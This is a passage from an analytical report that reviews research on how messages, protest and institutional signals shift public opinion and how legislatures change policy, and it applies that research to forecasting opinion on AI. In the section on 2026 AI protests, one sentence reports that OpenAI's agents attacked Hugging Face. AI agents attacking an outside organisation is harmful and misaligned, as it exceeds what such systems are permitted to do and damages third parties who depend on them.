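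The statements mainly changed the views of people who had disagreed with them. Pessimistic and balanced statements made optimists mention job losses more often, while the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among pessimists. This is consistent with Zaller's theory that people resist arguments they recognise as coming from the other side, because the politician was fictitious and participants had little to indicate which side the arguments came from. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if well-known Democrats and Republicans took opposing positions on AI.

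About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered again, and the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Donald Trump had won the presidency and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, which gave participants other politics to think about. Even so, a forecaster should not expect one speech to have a lasting effect unless other people repeat its message.

### Fearful and hopeful messages

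Other experiments have varied the tone of warnings about AI. For an unpublished master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna (who shared the results online under only a first name) randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, or no article. One article focused on the dangers, another emphasised efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

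The fearful article increased perceived risk the most. Nine per cent of its readers rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the comparison group. The article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. But readers found it less credible than the hopeful article, and this limited its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. According to an automatically generated summary on the discussion page, the hopeful article created more support for regulation, but chance could easily explain its higher average. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes some false positives likely. With only one article for each tone, some other feature of the writing could have caused the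 differences.

The dissertation's results are compatible with the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk was the least effective theme, because the two studies made different comparisons. Johanna found that reading about catastrophic risk made people more worried than reading nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about existential risk with messages on other subjects, such as jobs and children. A warning about extinction can therefore raise concern and still be a weak way to get people to act. In the dissertation, too, the effects on whether people intended to read more about AI risks or discuss them were fairly small.

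## How people react to protest, and how the two reactions differ

Institutional signals come from people and bodies the public already recognises as authorities. Protesters mostly lack that recognition and have to attract attention through their actions, which can win people over to a cause or put them off it.

### What a protest can do

The most obvious aim of protest is to get into the news. Activists can't control media coverage, but they can make it more likely by the way they stage events. Civil rights campaigners in the American South often planned marches for the morning so that television crews could fly the film to New York in time for the evening news. They chose Selma, Alabama, for voting-rights protests partly because it was close to the television stations in Montgomery. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) gives both examples.

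A protest also shows how many people care, and how much. Marching takes an afternoon, while signing an online petition takes a few seconds, so marching is stronger evidence of concern. In a threshold model, a march lets people who are waiting for others to act see how many already have. But a poor turnout may convince them that hardly anyone agrees. In Andreoni and colleagues' laboratory societies, faster news of other people's choices seems to have discouraged would-be instigators for this reason.

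Strikes, boycotts and blockades cost their targets money or disrupt their work, so they can succeed even if nobody changes their mind. The European campaign against GM food worked partly this way, because supermarkets feared losing customers.

Protest can also change how people see a movement's moderate groups. The radical flank effect is the effect of radical groups on support for the moderates or for the cause. It is positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if people hold the radicals' behaviour against the whole movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). He concluded that the rise of more radical black organisations had led white donors to give more to moderate ones. But donors are not typical of the public, and they could also have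 given more because civil rights were constantly in the news.

### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent by the middle of 1963. During those months, police in Birmingham, Alabama, turned dogs and fire hoses on peaceful demonstrators, and President Kennedy proposed a civil rights law on television. The 43-point rise was far above the working threshold of 10 points, even for a question whose answers are always volatile, but it faded almost as quickly. Because the protest and the institutional signal, Kennedy's proposal, came within weeks of each other, their effects can't be separated using the polls.

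Concern about crime and disorder followed a similar path later in the decade, rising from below 10 per cent to about 41 per cent in August 1967, after riots in Newark and Detroit.

Wasow studied black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 to see whether the protesters' tactics explain the difference. In counties close to nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Nonviolent protest also led to more news coverage of civil rights and more speeches about them in Congress, particularly when the police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, coverage and public concern shifted towards controlling crime.

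Places with riots differ from places without them in many other ways, so simply comparing their votes would be misleading. Wasow therefore used rainfall to estimate the effect of the riots that broke out in many cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, since fewer people riot in the rain. If rain in one week of April is otherwise unrelated to how people voted in November, any difference in votes between wet and dry places must come from the riots. Wasow estimates that violent protest moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans. He concludes that it probably decided the election, which Richard Nixon won by less than one percentage point of the popular vote.

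The range is wide, and the evidence is weaker than the number of counties suggests, because neighbouring counties share their weather. A wet week across a region is closer to one observation than to a hundred. The political scientist Ryan Enos, whom Blei quotes in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, also warns against drawing lessons from the 1960s, when racial tension was near its peak and riots were far more destructive than recent ones. Enos and two colleagues found the opposite reaction to the 1992 Los Angeles riot, after which some voters became more supportive of liberal education proposals.

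### Rallies in the rain

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied the same idea to peaceful rallies. The conservative Tea Party movement held its first coordinated rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due. Rain kept people at home in some places but not others.

To estimate the effect of one additional protester, researchers divide the difference in later votes by the difference in attendance. Suppose dry places sent one extra person per thousand to the rallies and cast ten extra Republican votes per thousand people at the next election. Each extra protester would have produced ten votes. Madestam and colleagues found that the actual number was well above one vote per protester. Places with good weather on the day of the rallies also had stronger local movements afterwards, more public support for Tea Party positions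 and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms.

These results fit threshold models, in which a few additional early participants can bring in many more. They are also evidence that protest can change what people think. Support for the Tea Party's positions rose, which should not have happened if the rallies had only revealed views that people already held, as Trump's victory seems to have done in the Pittsburgh experiment. But the Tea Party had an established party to work through and an election eighteen months away, which few protest movements have.

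### Fourteen recent movements

Studies of famous movements can't show how often protest works. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) instead started from a record of about 110,000 protests between January 2017 and May 2022 and picked out 14 sudden surges. The largest was the first Women's March, with more than 4 million participants. The smallest, such as the January 2020 protests against a possible war with Iran, had fewer than 30,000.

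They compared tweets, Google searches and survey answers before and after each surge began. A national change at that moment could come from the event that provoked the protests, so they also compared places:

effect of protest = (change in places with protests) − (change in places without).

The subtraction removes any change that happened everywhere, but it also removes any effect the protests had through national television, which reaches both kinds of place. As another check, Gethin and Pons looked separately at movements whose organisers had set the date in advance, such as the Women's Marches and the climate strike.

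The protests attracted a lot of attention. Searches on the protesters' subject rose by 1.7 standard deviations and tweets by 0.9, but both returned to normal within about two weeks. The share of people who named the issue as one of the country's three most important problems also rose, by about 0.15 standard deviations in the first month, but this increase disappeared after three or four months. For an issue that 10 per cent of people normally name, the increase would be about 4.5 percentage points. For movements planned in advance, it would be only about 1.5 points and would disappear after a month.

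Attitudes hardly changed after the protests. The share of liberal answers to policy questions rose by 0.8 points nationally, on average, and the rise was not significant for the movements planned in advance. When Gethin and Pons compared places with and without protests, they could rule out a change of more than 1 point.

The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. Across the country, liberal answers on racial issues rose by an average of about 4 points, and the share of people willing to consider voting for Trump fell by 2 or 3. The 4-point average is less than half of what would count as an abrupt shift, although answers to single questions may have moved further. The difference between places with and without protests was only 1 or 2 points, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between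 the places. The killing and the coverage of it may therefore have changed opinion more than the protests did.

The Women's Marches of 2017 and 2018 and the March for Our Lives all had more participants than the Floyd protests, but none of them consistently changed attitudes. This counts against the idea, which Gethin and Pons considered, that protests change minds once their size passes a threshold. Students started the March for Our Lives campaign after the Parkland shooting, so the finding also weakens the case that their campaign explains the rise in support for stricter gun laws.

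The earlier version of *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* suggests that exceptional media coverage explains why the 2020 protests were an exception. The revised version puts more weight on tactics. It suggests that protests that break rules have more effect than orderly ones, and reports that protests generally provoke no political backlash unless they turn violent. Because only one of the 14 movements was an exception, there is no way to tell whether the cause was coverage, tactics or the killing that prompted the protests. All 14 also made demands that Americans associate with liberals, and on most of these issues people already knew where their party stood. Attitudes to AI are less settled, so protesters may find them easier to change.

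### Extreme tactics

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Participants read about more or less extreme activism, such as protests for animal rights or against Trump or abortion. Extreme tactics were those that harmed others or were highly disruptive, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. These tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments, and for its central cause in five. People judged the actions immoral, felt less connection with the protesters and then identified less with the movement.

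Sympathisers reacted in much the same way. Conservatives thought less of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, according to *Activist's Dilemma*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about the research. The article also describes a pilot survey of 121 activists, in which all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action. They expected it to increase public support, so activists' forecasts of public reaction may be unreliable.

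*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports an experiment with 8,001 people in France. Participants learned about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, while a comparison group learned about none of these. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and the reductions were larger for more extreme actions. Support for a more moderate group did not rise, so the experiment found no positive radical flank effect.

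Two smaller studies found less damage to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that 178 Australian students and 511 British adults thought worse of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. Participants' support for the climate movement and for climate action did not fall measurably, but these studies could easily have been too small to detect a slight drop.

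### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best evidence for a positive effect comes from a real protest. Between 7 and 11 November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto gantries above it. Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest, knew about the plan and had YouGov survey British adults on 4 November. YouGov questioned 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

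Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. YouGov interviewed the same people twice, so the margin of error for the change is about 2.3 points if the correlation between their answers was 0.6. The rise of 2.6 points only just exceeds that margin.

It could also be explained by the United Nations climate conference COP27, which opened on 6 November and put the environment in the news anyway. The researchers' main argument rests on differences between individuals. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil between the two surveys also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. They did not become more supportive of climate policies, which one might expect if they had just been following news of the conference. This makes the radical flank explanation more plausible. But the study did not randomly assign people to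 hear about the blockade, and asking about both groups in one questionnaire may have made the contrast between them more obvious.

Support for climate policies rose overall, which Social Change Lab attributes mainly to COP27. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for the policies, though this could be due to chance. There was also weak evidence of polarisation, in that as people heard more about Just Stop Oil, support for climate policies tended to fall among those with little sympathy for Friends of the Earth and rise among sympathisers.

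### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Feinberg and colleagues asked about the activists who blocked the road, while Ostarek and colleagues asked about a group that did not. Someone can dislike Just Stop Oil and for that reason find Friends of the Earth sensible by comparison. Testori (2026) notes in *Do Words Matter?* that research on radical flanks studies how people compare factions rather than how they judge a radical act on its own.

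Experiments also ensure that every participant learns about the protest. James Ozden, in a critique that the notes *Feinberg et al., 2020* summarise, objects that outside the laboratory a peaceful march may get no coverage, while throwing soup on a Van Gogh painting gets coverage worldwide. Ozden, who is one of Ostarek's co-authors, concludes that a radical act can do more for a movement in total even if it persuades fewer of the people who see it. His point about attention is a good one, but it doesn't justify tactics that make the average viewer *less* supportive, because wider coverage then increases the total loss of support.

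Opposite reactions can also cancel out in a national average. Views of AI have done this in Pew's surveys, where the two parties have moved in opposite directions. Gethin and Pons found small average effects, which are compatible with some polarisation.

The French experiment is harder to reconcile with the British survey, which found a gain to a moderate group where the French experiment found none. In Britain, 87 per cent of people said they had heard of Just Stop Oil even before the blockade, and Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for half a century. People reading about a protest in a survey experiment may be less sure which group is radical and which is moderate. But earlier experiments by Brent Simpson and colleagues found a positive effect, so this can't be the full explanation. A forecaster should expect extreme tactics to reduce support for the group that uses them, and should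 treat any benefit to moderates as possible but small.

### Protest about AI since 2023

When Sam Altman spoke in London in May 2023, two or three protesters stood outside, according to the website Future Humanism. PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt the development of frontier AI models, started that year. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, an early announcement, invited people to protests in seven places in six countries. In June 2025, about 60 volunteers came to London for PauseAI's first conference, according to PauseAI UK, and a few dozen people demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's offices.

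Other activists chose more drastic methods. Stop AI, a group in San Francisco that wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In 2025, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London to demand a freeze on AI development. He later founded Stop the AI Race, which organised several of the marches in the table.

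| Date in 2026 | Place | Participants | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Company heads should publicly back a pause |
| March | San Francisco | nearly 200 | Each company should agree to pause if the others do |
| 11 July | San Francisco | between 200 and 400 | The same |
| 17 September | San Francisco | about two dozen | Stop the AI race |
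| 14 November | San Francisco | about 150 | A US–China treaty against superintelligence |
| 19 November | New York and San Francisco | about 30 and about 90 | Halt AI; ban AI systems that improve themselves |
| 21 November | London | hundreds | Tighter regulation and a pause |

The attendance counts are rough. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* attributes the figure of 500 for February to Pull the Plug, one of the organisers, while PauseAI (2026) claimed only "more than 300". For the July march, Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) gives about 400 people, and Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* just over 200.

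The marches of 2026 were much larger than those of previous years, but they did not keep growing. The July march took place on the day OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, which was not yet public. By 17 September, the attack was public and Amodei's essay was five days old, but Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters at a software conference that morning. In November, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, Stop the AI Race announced rallies in about 20 cities. The one outside OpenAI drew about 150 people, according to Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026). Five days later, Anthropic's shares began trading in New York, and Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) reported about 30 protesters there and several arrests. Two days after that, hundreds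 marched in London according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026), about the same number as in February.

Only a few hundred people march about AI, even after the summer's incidents and the companies' own warnings. Those should have started a cascade of public protest if fear of AI had been close to causing one, so most people's threshold for marching must be high.

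Trazzi's demand on the companies follows the same logic. He wants the head of each major AI company to promise to pause if every other major company credibly does too. In Granovetter's terms, each company would declare a threshold of 100 per cent of its competitors. No company would pause alone, but if they all promised publicly and believed each other, they could all pause at once. The group's website cites a January interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked about a collective pause.

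The protesters do not all want the same thing. The November marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* all feared human extinction or loss of control. Pull the Plug, whose founders include a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Its invitation to a London march on 5 December, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists concerns about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage. Existential risk was the least effective theme in message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, so a broader list might attract more people. But it also makes it harder for onlookers to tell what a large crowd wants.

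### What these protests could do to opinion

None of the experiments and surveys above involved a protest about AI. National polls are poorly suited to measuring the effect of marches this small. Suppose 5 per cent of the public heard about a march and support for its demand rose by 4 points among them. The national figure would rise by 0.2 points, and pollsters would have to interview about 480,000 people both before and after the march to detect it. The flat Reuters/Ipsos figures on AI getting out of control can rule out only a large and lasting effect of the protests before October 2026.

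Judging by other movements, AI protests have probably had very little effect on public opinion. Even the smallest protest surges that Gethin and Pons studied involved thousands of people, and most of the surges they studied did not change public opinion. A radical flank effect, in which Stop AI makes PauseAI look moderate by comparison, is also unlikely for now because few people seem to have heard of both groups.

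Violence against AI companies or their staff would probably get far more coverage than any march. Violence is also the tactic with the clearest evidence of backlash in the other movements studied, but that evidence concerns crowds or organised groups. If one person attacked an AI company and every protest group condemned it, people might not blame the groups, and the attack could even make them look moderate. Any forecast of which way public opinion would move in such a case relies on analogy.

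### Local opposition to data centres

Opponents of data centres have more leverage than the marchers because developers usually need local permission to build. Opponents can fill planning meetings, sue or campaign for ballot measures, and each month of delay costs the developer money. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, had counted 142 groups in 24 American states by early 2025. It estimated that $64 billion worth of projects had been blocked or delayed.

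These groups don't need to change national opinion, since most Americans already oppose new data centres. In a small town, a few dozen determined residents can have a lot of influence. One victory may also lead to others, because when a county turns a project down, neighbouring residents learn that it can be done, which could lower their thresholds for trying. If so, refusals should cluster in space and time more than the locations of proposed projects would explain, which a researcher could check using planning records.

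Local opposition to data centres is ambiguous evidence for forecasts about frontier AI, because someone who objects mainly to higher electricity bills might stop objecting if the developer paid for a new substation. But local groups give people who are worried about AI a place to meet and a record of having won something. Pull the Plug already lists data centre expansion among its complaints.

### The two reactions compared

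The table sets protest beside institutional signals. Cells marked "AI" rest on evidence about AI. All the others rest on analogy with other issues.

| | Protest | Institutional signals |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Sharp rise online, gone within about two weeks | AI: searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low around the 2023 statement |
| Perceived norms | No direct measurement in the studies above | Perceived support rose at once after the 2015 marriage ruling |
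| Personal attitudes | Usually no change; about 4 points after George Floyd's death | No reliable change after the ruling. AI: no clear jump after the warnings of September 2026 |
| Backlash | Extreme tactics cost a group support, and violence can cost votes | Anti-gay bias rose in states that had not legalised same-sex marriage |
| Duration | Three or four months for an issue's importance; at least 18 months for Tea Party votes | AI: a politician's statement had no effect on policy preferences after two months |
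| Effect on lawmakers | More conservative votes after Tea Party rallies; state police reforms after the 2020 protests | A ruling limits which laws they can pass; a statement does not |

The protest column contains no evidence about AI. The AI evidence in the other column is weak because it comes from search data, polls that repeated few questions, and an experiment with a fictitious politician.

Protests differ most clearly from rulings and elections in what people learn about each other. Everyone can learn from a ruling or an election result, on the same day, where the country stands. A march shows that some people care a great deal, but not how many agree with them, since most of the country stayed at home. That may be why protests attract much attention but change few minds. The Tea Party rallies, which did change views, also started local groups that kept recruiting.

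Protest may have more influence on lawmakers than on the public. Madestam and colleagues found that members of Congress voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts. Political Science Now's *Will the recent Black Lives Matter protests lead to police reform?* reports a substantial correlation between media attention to protests about policing and legislative activity on policing. But the effect depends on who has to act. *Defended or defunded?*, a study of the 300 largest American cities, found that the 2020 protests led states to adopt police reforms but did not change city police budgets, even though changing them was a central demand.

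None of the studies in the table tested a protest and an institutional signal on the same people, so each row compares different publics, questions and decades. In practice the two also occur together, as in 1963, when a president responded to protesters within weeks. An experiment like the one suggested for Amodei's essay could separate their effects if it attributed the same demand to marchers, a chief executive or a court, and measured perceived norms as well as personal attitudes.

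## Why legislatures change policy in jumps

Where American opinion follows a steady trend, it moves by about one point a year, but laws on the same issues often stay unchanged for decades and then change within a single session. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. This happens because lawmakers can attend to only a few problems at a time, and voting rules stop most bills that have majority support. Lawmakers also misjudge what voters want, and the opportunity to pass a bill may end before anyone has written it.

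### Limited attention

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied the idea to policy in a 1993 book. They argue that a legislature leaves most issues to committees and agencies, which mostly continue what they did the year before. Suppose a problem grows by one unit a year, and lawmakers turn to it only when policy has fallen eight units behind. Policy does not change for seven years, then moves eight units at once. A legislature with unlimited attention would have changed policy by one unit each year.

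Attention can also reinforce itself. When a policy gets a bad reputation, courts and rival committees begin to claim authority over it, and their involvement produces more criticism. Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets*, use American news coverage of pesticides as the classic case. On average, 93 per cent of articles were favourable before 1957 and 29 per cent afterwards. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which made the dangers of pesticides famous, came out five years after that shift.

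Bad publicity may still not be enough to change a policy. Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, argues that defenders of a policy can usually say that it has worked for a long time and that replacing it is risky. Large changes become likely when events discredit that defence and a credible alternative exists. His example of a discredited policy is mortgage regulation after the financial crisis of 2007.

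A few hand-picked cases can't show how common such jumps are, so researchers turned to government budgets, which cover every policy area every year. Epp and Baumgartner calculated 3,831 yearly changes in inflation-adjusted US federal spending across 66 categories between 1947 and 2012. Most changes in such data range from a cut of 5 per cent to a rise of 15 per cent, but a few exceed 150 per cent. Compared with a bell curve of the same spread, the data contain more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and far more huge ones.

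Kurtosis measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from rare extreme values. To calculate it, researchers divide each number's distance from the average by the standard deviation, raise the result to the fourth power and take the average. Suppose one budget rises by 5 per cent in half of all years and falls by 5 per cent in the other half. Another stays flat in 96 years out of 100, rises by 25 per cent in two and falls by 25 per cent in two. The yearly changes in both budgets have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, but their kurtosis is 1 for the first budget and 0.04 × (25/5)⁴ = 25 for the second, compared with 3 for a bell curve.

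Because a single extreme year can dominate this figure, budget researchers prefer L-kurtosis, a related measure that is less sensitive to outliers and cannot exceed 1. It is 0.123 for a bell curve and 0.621 for the US budget data. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing debate about whether L-kurtosis is the best measure, but the gap between these two values is too wide for the choice of measure to explain.

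Similar patterns appear in other countries. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that institutional friction, the resistance a decision meets on its way through government, increases at later stages of the policy process in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. A forecaster should therefore expect steadier movement in early stages, such as hearings, than in laws and budgets. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) links differences between countries' budget patterns to differences in their formal institutions.

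Some jumps in a budget are not changes of policy. Epp and Baumgartner labelled the top and bottom 10 per cent of yearly changes as punctuations, and found that 49 per cent of them were at least partly reversed within a year. In 28 per cent of cases, the reversal undid at least half of the change. Spending on disaster relief jumps after a hurricane and drops again, so one year's spending is a poor predictor of the next year's (the correlation is 0.20). Spending on space flight jumped in the early 1960s for the Moon landings and never fell back to its earlier level, and its year-to-year correlation is 0.95.

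Epp and Baumgartner also cite a study of Britain by Peter John and Shaun Bevan. About half of the punctuations in that study were procedural adjustments or happened with almost no public attention, so limited attention is a poor explanation for them.

### The pivotal senator

Even a bill that has everyone's attention still needs the votes that the rules require. In the US Senate, opponents can filibuster most bills, or delay them indefinitely, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. If the president vetoes a bill, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators if all of them vote. A pivotal member is the lawmaker whose vote decides whether a bill clears a required majority.

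The political scientist Keith Krehbiel built a theory of lawmaking around these members in 1998. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' page on *Pivotal Politics*, he argues that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the White House, because the deciding vote is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto.

Suppose all 100 senators are ranked from the most supportive of a bill to the most opposed. Each has a score for willingness and votes for the bill if the score is above zero. Scores fall by one point from each senator to the next, and the 55th senator has a score of +0.5, so 55 senators are in favour. Now suppose that events raise every senator's score by the same amount, and that the House of Representatives would pass the bill by whatever majority it needs.

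| Rise in every senator's score | Senators in favour | If the president supports the bill | If the president vetoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | No law | No law |
| 4 | 59 | No law | No law |
| 5 | 60 | Law | No law |
| 11 | 66 | Law | No law |
| 12 | 67 | Law | Law |

The first four points of movement among senators don't change the law. The fifth wins over the 60th senator, and the whole bill becomes law if the president supports it. Senators moved by the same small amount each time, but anyone watching only the law would see a long standstill and then a sudden change.

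Real senators cluster by party rather than being evenly spaced, so there may be a wide gap between the last supporter in one party and the first potential supporter in the other. Opinion in the chamber could then move a long way without adding a vote, and several senators could switch together once it crossed the gap.

The example also treats the bill as fixed. In Krehbiel's model, according to lecture slides from the University of Georgia, the median legislator proposes the bill, the filibuster pivot decides whether to let it pass, the president signs or vetoes it, and the veto pivot decides whether a veto stands.

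To see how this affects the size of a change, suppose the 100 senators prefer laws of strictness 1, 2, and so on up to 100, and the president would sign whatever passes. Tightening or loosening the law takes 60 votes, so the senator at 41 is pivotal for tightening and the senator at 60 is pivotal for loosening. A law already between 41 and 60 is stuck because too many senators oppose moving it in either direction. Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval.

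A law at 38 can move only a little, because the senator at 41 will accept only something closer to 41 than the present law is, which means nothing stricter than 44. If the law is at 30, the same senator will accept anything up to 52, so the middle of the chamber gets what it wants and the law jumps to about 50. Big changes happen when the existing law is far from what the chamber wants, which explains why the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model can describe policy swings as often dramatic, while notes on Krehbiel's book at adambrown.info describe most changes as incremental.

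Gradual persuasion produces only small steps if lawmakers can keep rewriting the bill. If the law is at 45 on a scale of strictness and every senator becomes five points stricter, the pivotal senator moves from 41 to 46 and will accept a law as strict as 47, which is as far from 46 as the current law is. A large jump requires an election that replaces the pivotal member with someone very different, or a change in the world that leaves the old law's effects far from what the pivotal member wants. Rules written for weak AI systems could become outdated as the systems improve, even if no one amends the rules.

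The Senate's threshold is easier for a forecaster to use than Granovetter's thresholds because it is written down and is the same for every ordinary bill, and anyone can count how many declared supporters a bill still needs. A citizen's threshold for joining a protest is unrecorded, differs from person to person, and may change as standing out becomes more or less risky. But a forecaster can't predict from the Senate's rule how senators will vote, and some may wait for colleagues to move first, which gives them personal thresholds as well.

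A Senate majority can change the rule. In 2013 and 2017 the Senate reduced the votes needed to end debate on presidential nominations from 60 to a simple majority. Certain budget bills can already pass with a simple majority.

Krehbiel's main opponents think he underestimates the power of parties. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, for example, argue that majority leaders keep bills off the floor if most of their own party dislikes them. A bill could then have enough supporters to pass and still never come to a vote.

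### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 why a bill's chance often comes and goes quickly. He started from the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces to Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. In that model, problems, solutions and decision-makers exist separately and combine unpredictably, so people do not identify a problem and then look for a solution.

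Kingdon sorted this activity into three streams: the problems people are worried about, the proposals specialists have worked out, and the political conditions, such as the public mood and who holds office. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide, and most windows close unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that the proposal may have to exist in advance, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work one out.

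An invented example shows why it matters to have a proposal ready. In it, a problem has lawmakers' attention in 10 per cent of months, a workable proposal exists in 30 per cent, and there is political will in 20 per cent. If these are independent, all three coincide in 0.6 per cent of months, or about once in 14 years. If a proposal is always ready, they coincide in 2 per cent of months, or about once in four years. In reality the three affect each other, since a disaster can raise attention and political will together.

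The Superfund law of 1980 fits Kingdon's account well. Love Canal had made toxic waste a national problem, and federal officials had begun drafting a law before the site became famous. Congress passed it in December, when everyone involved knew that the window would close within weeks as a new president and Senate majority took office.

A window can also open without a bill passing. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. By the following April, two senators had proposed requiring background checks for sales at gun shows and online. President Obama and a large majority in polls supported the proposal, but it received only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. In 2022, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, senators negotiated a much narrower bill that left out universal background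 checks, and 65 of them voted for it.

Cairney considers the flexibility of Kingdon's metaphor a weakness and complains that most scholars apply it superficially. Researchers can always find a problem, a proposal and some political will after a law passes and conclude that a window was open, or say that political will was missing after a bill fails. They can test the idea only if they decide in advance what would count as a problem, a proposal and political will, and record the cases in which nothing happened.

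### What lawmakers think voters want

Political will depends partly on what lawmakers believe their voters want, but few lawmakers have good polls of their districts. They learn from calls, letters and public meetings, which attract people with strong views. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, tested how accurate lawmakers' beliefs are. In October 2014 they asked about 1,800 state legislators and candidates what percentage of people in their district agreed with various statements. They compared the answers with a survey of 56,200 members of the public that used almost identical statements.

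| Statement | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Require background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Always allow abortion as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Give legal status to certain illegal immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Allow same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Let police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |
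| Let employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |

When politicians from either party misjudged the public, they always guessed that it was more conservative than it was. Republicans' errors were larger. The guesses followed real differences between districts but were too conservative in most of them.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that the bias comes from differences in which constituents contact their legislators. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 per cent more likely than Democrats to report having contacted their member of the House, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. If this explanation is right, the bias could change direction if another group became more active, and they mention protest after Trump's election as a possible cause of such a change.

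Later researchers agree that politicians misjudge the public but dispute the reason. The Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* discusses newer studies that found a large false consensus effect, in which people in influential positions assume that the public shares their views, and less evidence of an overall conservative bias. In an experiment reported in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, elected representatives who were encouraged not to project their views onto voters became less likely to overestimate support for policies they favoured, but no better at identifying what the majority wanted.

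The largest error in the table may partly reflect a sensible forecast of how people would vote. In 2016 referendums on extending background checks for gun sales, Nevada voters narrowly approved the proposal and Maine voters narrowly rejected it, although national polls had long shown overwhelming support for background checks. A politician who guessed 48 per cent underestimated support in surveys but came close to the vote after a campaign.

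Errors of this size allow lawmakers to change position suddenly even when voters' opinions haven't changed. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls, or one poll of constituents, changed how legislators voted. If many lawmakers underestimate support for a policy and a referendum or an election corrects them all in the same week, their positions could change at once. To find out whether lawmakers misjudge opinion on AI, researchers would first have to ask them to estimate it in their districts.

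### How a new law reduces demand for more

A law can itself cause an abrupt shift in the polls. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares voters with a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. In its simplest form, the model is

*D* = *W* − *P*,

where *W* is how much of a policy the public wants, *P* is how much there is and *D* is the demand for more. When the government raises *P*, demand falls even if *W* stays the same.

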